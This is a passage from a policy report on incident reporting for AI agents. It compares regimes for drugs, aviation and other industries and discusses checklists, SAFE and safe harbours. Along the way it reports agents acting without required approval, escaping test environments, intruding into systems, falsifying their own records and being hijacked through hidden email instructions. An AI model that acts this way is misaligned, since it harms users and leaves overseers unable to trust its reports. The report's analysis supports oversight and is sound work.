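Under staged reporting, a company files a short notice first and an explanation later, so it has less reason to wait until it is sure of the facts. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (2026) compares five regulators and finds that only China requires a preliminary notice within 24 hours of any death that a medicine may have caused, followed by a complete report within 15 days.

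The FDA's list of potential signals is a later version of the same idea. The FDA says that listing a drug does not mean it causes the suspected reaction, but doctors can watch for that reaction while the agency investigates.

For the budgeting app, the first notice could go out within a day of discovery. It would list the product, model version, kind of payment affected and whether the agent was still running. Customers could then restore their payments, and the model's developer could search for the same fault in other apps. The second report, perhaps two weeks later, would contain the relevant logs, the cause and the repair. Other companies could learn from a final public account how to test their own agents.

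Early notices will include false alarms. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* analyses 172 European signals, and regulators closed 71 of them without changing the product's information. A false alarm about an agent would often do less harm than one about a drug, because switching off an agent's access to payments for two days is a nuisance, while patients who lose a medicine may have no good substitute.

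The regime must also require the company to correct its first notice, without penalizing it for honest mistakes. OpenAI's first email to Australia understated what its agent had reached. A prompt correction would have mattered more to the officials handling the incident than a polished final report.

Publication is harder to time for agents than for drugs, because the details of an agent's failure can help attackers in a way that a warning about liver damage does not. Suppose the app company discovers that a hidden sentence in an email can make its agent send money to a stranger. If it publishes the sentence on the first day, thieves can use it before the agent is repaired. The company could instead warn customers to disconnect their bank accounts while sharing the details confidentially with the developer and other affected companies, then publish them after the repair. The delay needs a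 limit, though, or a company could withhold the details indefinitely by saying the repair isn't finished.

### Why a week matters more for an agent

Delay does more harm when thousands of copies of one model share a fault. Suppose a model cancels the wrong payment once in every 100,000 tasks, and apps use it for two million tasks a day. That makes 20 wrong cancellations a day. If a company takes the full 15 days that California's law allows before reporting, 300 more cases occur in that time, and 7,300 occur during a year's wait for an anonymised summary.

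Developers also replace models within months, so a process as slow as drug withdrawal would often produce findings about a model that nobody uses any more. Some findings still apply to later models. The evaluator's test environment that several developers' models escaped would have been just as unsafe for the next model, and a new model may inherit a flaw from the old one's training.

The last stage, repair, can be much faster for AI agents than in medicine. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it, or block a dangerous tool, for every customer on the same day. Drug withdrawals vary by country. Onakpoya and colleagues found that 16 of the 95 drugs linked to deaths stayed on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them. If a repair takes a day but starts only after a three-week wait for a complete report, nearly all the avoidable harm comes from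 the wait.

A central repair fixes only the systems the developer controls, not copies of a model that customers have downloaded or another developer's model with the same weakness. If the budgeting app's approval check failed because of a mistake in the app's own code, the model's developer could not repair it. Every company that had copied the code would need to hear about the mistake and fix its own version.

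## Expert interviews, sector comparisons and proposals for AI agents

A company can check its AI agent for a fault found in another company's agent only if a report describes that fault precisely. Researchers largely agree on what such a report should contain, but they disagree about who should file it, who should read it and whether filing should protect a company from penalties. Nobody appears to have tested any of the proposed schemes on AI agents, so the arguments rest on expert judgement and comparisons with other industries.

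### What 23 experts would record

Pustozerova and colleagues listed what a report should contain after someone compromises an agent's security. Two of the paper's 25 authors edited it, and the other 23 appear to be the experts whose advice it combines. They include university security researchers and staff of Microsoft, IBM, Qualcomm and Huawei, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The paper describes no interviews and doesn't give the number of experts who backed each idea, and its authors do not necessarily endorse every part of it. The list is a useful checklist from people who know how attackers work, but the paper is not evidence that using it would speed up learning from incidents.

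An agent's failure develops over many steps, and each step can look reasonable on its own. The checklist therefore has 17 fields, most of them about what the agent was able to do, what it did, and who or what influenced it.

Two of the fields record how much autonomy the design allowed and how much the agent exercised during the incident. The budgeting app's design required its agent to ask before cancelling the care-home payment, but the agent cancelled it without asking. A report that described only the design would make the agent look safer than it was.

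The experts also propose tracing each request to the person or agent that started it and recording whose permissions the agent used for each tool. When Amazon's agent Kiro deleted a live system, the company blamed an engineer's unusually broad permissions. Such a record would have let an investigator check that explanation.

An attacker can plant a false note in an agent's memory that the agent acts on weeks later, so investigators need to know everything the agent read from its memory or wrote to it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but the experts warn that a slow attack of this kind could go unrecognised for longer.

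Several agents working together can cause harm even when each does its own job properly. The checklist covers which agents took part, what messages they exchanged and which communication protocols they used. For the OpenAI agents that shared a message board, a complete entry would include more than 70,000 messages and files, so somebody would have to summarise it.

The experts leave open which fields should be compulsory and what period before and after an incident companies should record. Both choices affect companies' costs. A small business that has to fill in 17 technical fields for every incident may choose not to report its incidents.

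### Tracing an incident to its causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that accident investigators developed for human error. In aviation, for example, investigators trace a pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to decisions by the airline. The paper's framework for agents divides the causes of incidents into three kinds.

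| Cause | Where to look | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools | A filter misses malicious text |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent met | A web page contains hidden instructions |
| Cognitive errors | What the agent observed, understood, decided and did | The agent treats the hidden text as its user's request |

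"Cognitive" here describes mistakes visible in the agent's behaviour. The framework does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

The three examples in the table could all belong to one incident, but each could be fixed in a different way, often by a different company. The developer can train the model to resist such text, the app's maker can improve the filter, and either can block the page.

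To find the causes of an incident, an investigator needs activity logs, access to the system, documentation of the system, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Data | In the report | Kept for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Extracts without sensitive details | All inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times |
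| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, settings, links to public documents | Training details, records of recent changes, secure access for rerunning the task |
| Tool information | Each tool's name, version and powers | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors, and how the agent got access |

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak shows why the second column isn't always enough. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Public accounts show that the scaffolding let the malicious text in and the private data out, but not whether the model treated the instructions as a genuine request or identified them as hostile and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might show which happened, though it doesn't always reflect how a model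 reached its answer.

Companies may delete evidence of an incident before anyone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. Under the 30-day default, if a budgeting app user notices a missing payment on her statement after three weeks, the app company has nine days left to request the model's logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents handle money or use people's accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem.

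### A sample report

The report below covers the cancelled care-home payment. The cause and dates are invented. It combines fields from both checklists and adds a column showing who could read each entry.

| Field | Entry | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Agent cancelled a €900 monthly standing order to a care home without asking | Public |
| Timing | Event 4 May, complaint 25 May, fault confirmed 27 May | Recipient |
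| Current risk | Agent's payment access switched off on 27 May; about 3,000 similar cancellations under review | Public |
| Versions | Model 4.2, app 7.1 | Public |
| Task | Cancel subscriptions the customer no longer uses | Public |
| Autonomy by design | Must ask before touching any payment above €200 | Public |
| Autonomy in the event | Acted without asking | Public |
| Delegation | Customer instructed the main agent, which used her bank permissions | Recipient |
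| Other agents | A mail-searching agent found no emails from the payee and listed the payment as unused | Recipient |
| Memory | Main agent read a stored note that the customer wanted to cut costs; no sign of tampering | Recipient |
| Tools | Bank connection accepted the cancellation and returned "success" | Recipient |
| System cause | Approval check measured the money an action would move, and a cancellation moves none | Public after repair |
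| Contextual cause | Payee's name did not mention care | Recipient |
| Cognitive error | Agent took a lack of emails as proof that the customer no longer used the service | Public |
| Evidence kept | Complete logs and matching bank records | Investigators |

Another company could test for the same mistake in minutes by asking its agent to cancel a large payment and checking whether it stops for approval. The test wouldn't require the customer's emails or the care home's name.

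To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that reporters choose from categories instead of writing free text, with each category broad enough to contain several incidents. But the most useful entry in the sample is the sentence about the approval check. A menu would probably reduce it to "scaffolding fault", from which another developer would learn almost nothing. Categories work for statistics, but a reporting scheme will also need some free text, checked by a person, if it is to help other companies fix anything.

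### Attacks on the reports themselves

A detailed report is also useful to attackers. One of the 17 fields covers the authentication tokens an agent used, which work like passwords. If the tokens still work, anyone who obtains the report can use them. A scheme could avoid this by recording a code that identifies each token but can't be used in its place.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe subtler risks. An attacker might break into a company's agent solely to trigger a compulsory report, hoping it will reveal trade secrets. An attacker who knows what the scheme records could also design an attack that leaves those records looking normal. A long report also gives a dishonest insider or a compromised agent more room to hide confidential data in harmless-looking text.

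Publishing only totals doesn't remove the danger. Suppose a regulator publishes the total for a category only once it reaches five reports. If a company files four false reports under different names and then sees a total of five, it knows that somebody else had that kind of incident. In a market with three or four large developers, it may be able to guess who. The regulator could check reporters' identities, or add a small random error to each total so that no single report is visible. But if only a handful of companies reported, the errors would obscure the real figures.

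The experts infer these risks from attacks on other systems, and the paper gives no example of anyone attacking an AI incident scheme in these ways. Still, the risks are a reason for the company to keep most of the evidence in storage it can't alter without detection, and to send the recipient only what the recipient needs.

### Nine industries compared

For guidance, Wei and Heim started from a set of key articles and identified nine American industries with well-established systems for reporting failures: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They drew seven dimensions from the research literature, then picked reporting systems in each industry and classified them along those dimensions.

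| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding someone accountable |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk had gone | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
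| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

Deadlines are missing from the list, although AI lawmakers have argued over them a good deal.

In these industries, companies usually file mandatory reports with regulators, while agencies without power to punish tend to run schemes for learning from incidents. Wei and Heim think reporters trust such agencies more. They also note that a regulator may not want reports that make its own work look bad, as the FAA's incomplete count of near collisions in the 1980s might suggest.

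A neutral recipient is not enough, though. The American railway regulator copied aviation's confidential system and hired the same trusted recipient, NASA, to run it, but the railway version had far less success. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. The 23 may have included large employers, so the share of workers covered could be higher than 3%.

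Wei and Heim suspect that AI could go the same way. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share details of their models. Their staff rarely have unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. Harm from AI also occurs in many industries, so no single group of professionals would see the scheme as its own.

By one estimate, 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the FAA. At least ten smaller sources supplement the main reporting system. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. This supports collecting reports from several groups. However, bird strikes often leave visible evidence and seldom embarrass anyone, so incidents involving AI agents are unlikely to be reported at as high a rate.

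Too many separate reporting duties also cause problems. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. One alternative is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes a single report of an incident such as a chemical spill or rail accident and passes it to the right agencies.

Vague definitions also make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. American rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects car makers had to hand over, and some makers denied that the faults affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for those same faults. An AI company could similarly dispute whether copied data counts as "serious harm to property".

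Wei and Heim chose industries with established regimes, so their study can't show how often similar regimes fail or whether industries with no regime do worse. It covers only the United States and does not weigh costs against benefits, as they acknowledge. It is better evidence of which designs commonly occur together than of which ones prevent accidents.

### What reformers propose

Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI makes seven recommendations:

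1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

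The brief's main evidence is the agent incidents of 2026. Several places already had reporting laws, but the public learned of these incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers, which is good evidence that the laws miss important events. The second recommendation would probably make the most immediate difference, since all the well-dated agent incidents that year happened in companies' own tests or example tasks. The fourth recommendation would have helped Hugging Face trace its intruder.

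The number of near misses could strain such a regime. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for each harmful event in healthcare. At that rate, a developer with ten harmful incidents a year might have to file up to 3,000 additional reports with officials. The developer could send near misses in batches, but the FDA's hidden device summaries show how easily batched reports can go unseen.

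*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for CSET at Georgetown University, draws on other industries to propose a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim describe the plan as "federated", with government, companies and nonprofits all using one reporting standard. A common standard would avoid overlapping requirements like the 45 in cybersecurity. The evidence for combining the two kinds of reporting comes mainly from aviation, where pilots can report voluntarily to NASA without affecting any mandatory report. The railways' experience suggests that companies may not report voluntarily.

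*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would legally require incident reporting on national security grounds. It groups frontier AI development with civilian nuclear power, aviation and dangerous life-science research. The comparison suits agents that cause large-scale harm, such as by attacking a power grid, better than agents that cause minor harm, such as by cancelling a standing order.

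*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and gradually get it back if they take part in good faith. The deposit works like a penalty collected in advance. In the earlier example, the app company would report only if discovery cost it more than $20 million extra, and few companies would volunteer to pay a deposit of that size.

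### SAFE, the industry's own plan

The most detailed plan for AI agents comes from companies. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, asked for comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the drafters. NVIDIA started the alliance, which moved to the Linux Foundation in September, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

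Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft's rules. Members would report an AI system that enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report some near misses. They would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive adds that customers would hear of a credible data exposure within 72 hours.

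The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." This rule would have ruled out Google's reason for not publishing Gemini's intrusions, which was that the model had not been misaligned. In the Australian case, if OpenAI had belonged to SAFE and the deadlines had run from 12 August, by which time its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion, its confidential report would have been due by 18 August and a public account by about 11 September, 12 days before the breach became public.

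But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when it published the draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a separate agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It found that how the companies use the agreement was unclear. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that warnings must reach the right people in time, which did not happen in Australia.

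SAFE's rules focus on security, so they would probably not cover the care-home payment. The agent had permission to use the woman's account and revealed nothing confidential.

Critics mostly object that SAFE offers companies no immunity. Members would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other evidence. The technology company TinyFish's newsletter *flight recorders without immunity* points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand all of it. The draft does not change regulators' or victims' legal rights, which a private alliance could not waive anyway. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) adds that reports would go to the alliance, whereas pilots send theirs to NASA. The Linux Foundation says SAFE should be neutral, with no single company in control.

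NVIDIA answers that security companies already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, an NVIDIA vice-president, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". However, a company sharing threat information usually describes what a criminal did to it, whereas under SAFE it would describe what its own agent did to somebody else, which is far more useful to a plaintiff.

The proposals compare as follows.

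| Proposal | Who would report | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Developers, by law | Existing laws missed the 2026 incidents | Near misses could overwhelm officials; a duty may discourage companies from looking |
| Dixon and Frase | Mandatory and voluntary reporters | Aviation uses both kinds | Few railway companies joined a voluntary scheme |
| *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* | AI companies, by law | Other security-critical industries have strict rules | Threshold would exclude everyday harm |
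| IAPS | Developers, with deposits or legal protection | Fear of liability deters reporting | Sweeping immunity for polluters went with more pollution |
| SAFE | Members, by agreement | Aviation's confidential system; sharing of security threats | No immunity; leading developers absent |

### Safe harbour and accountability

In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measures only what physicians say they would do, but the result is consistent with the fall in aviation reporting after the Dutch prosecution. GovAI and IAPS both want AI developers to have some protection.

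The case against giving AI companies immunity for reporting incidents is that they are more responsible than a pilot who misheard an instruction. They chose to sell the agent and profit from it, and their customers can't inspect the product. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, explains how immunity encouraged him to report his own mistake. A reader replied that lawmakers would struggle to offer AI companies the same immunity after a summer in which agents escaped. Accascina conceded the point and said that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

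A law could bar the woman's lawyer from using the app company's report in court, but still let the lawyer obtain the original logs and sue over the missed care-home payment. This would preserve her rights but give the company little relief, since the logs are the more damaging evidence. Any protection strong enough to change the company's decision would probably leave its victims worse off.

Near misses mostly avoid this conflict because nobody has been harmed and needs compensation. Wei and Heim find a consensus among safety researchers that those who report their own near misses should not be punished for it. A safe harbour limited to near misses would therefore be easier to defend, though companies might describe small harms as near misses to qualify.

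### Publishing lessons without helping attackers

Accascina argues in the CircleID article that reports should stay confidential but lessons should be public by default. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time, and the company involved would not decide alone whether publication was safe. He warns that if lessons stayed private, developers outside SAFE would keep making mistakes that its members already understood. Those developers could include anyone who downloads an open model and builds an agent.

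Security specialists have reason to be cautious about publishing flaws, and software makers often wait until they have repaired them. But Wei and Heim point out that failures in AI models are probabilistic and harder to fix. A developer may reduce the chance that hidden instructions in an email will fool its agent from 10% to 1% without ever reaching zero, so a flaw that can't be published until it is completely repaired might never be published.

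The two sides disagree less about faults that an attacker can't use. For example, the mistake in the sample report's approval check causes unwanted cancellations but doesn't let a stranger send himself money, so the company could publish it quickly. For the hidden email, it could publish the kind of attack and a way to test defences but withhold the exact words. An outside reviewer would have to make that judgement.

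### The developer or the deploying company

A duty on developers is easier to enforce because there are few of them. A developer can notice that agents in many apps have made the same mistake and can change the model. But it may see only part of each incident, and if it has agreed to store no data, it may soon have nothing to examine. The developer of an open model usually sees even less, because customers run their own copies.

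The company that deploys an agent knows the customer and the agent's tools and permissions, and it hears complaints first. There may be thousands of such companies, many with no one who can tell a model's error from a fault in their own code. If each had to explain what caused an incident, some would guess and others would say nothing.

Incident reporting for AI agents could divide the work as pesticide reporting does. Doctors, poison centres and farm workers report pesticide incidents locally, and state and national agencies pass on those of wider importance. For agents, the deploying company could describe the harm, preserve its logs, and send its report to the model's developer and the outside recipient at the same time. The developer would then add the technical cause. For an open model with no active developer, the outside recipient would have to look for patterns itself.

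This takes small companies some time, but they could skip most of the 17 fields. The budgeting app's maker knows what its approval check did but can't know how someone else trained the model.

### Should agents file reports themselves?

An agent could save staff effort by filling in much of the form itself as soon as something went wrong. Axios reports that Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compares the harness, the software around the model that monitors everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

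An aircraft's recorder doesn't depend on the pilot's account, which is a reason to have the harness, rather than the agent, produce the record. An agent that files its own report is describing its own conduct, and METR found that OpenAI's agents sometimes falsified such records. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents might behave differently if they knew that certain actions triggered a report, and that an attacker could use a reporting agent to leak secrets or insert false information.

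Honest agents can also miss what went wrong. The budgeting agent's own summary would probably list four unused subscriptions as successfully cancelled. Raw records, by contrast, are hard to interpret, because an entry like "clicked at this position on the screen" doesn't show that the agent approved a payment. Software has to translate such entries into actions a person can understand, and security researchers are still working on how to do that reliably.

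A safer arrangement would have the harness record events in a log the agent can't change. A separate program would then flag possible incidents and draft the report, which could include the agent's explanation as one piece of evidence. Someone at the company would still have to check and sign the draft, since a law can penalise a company, but not its agent, for a false report.
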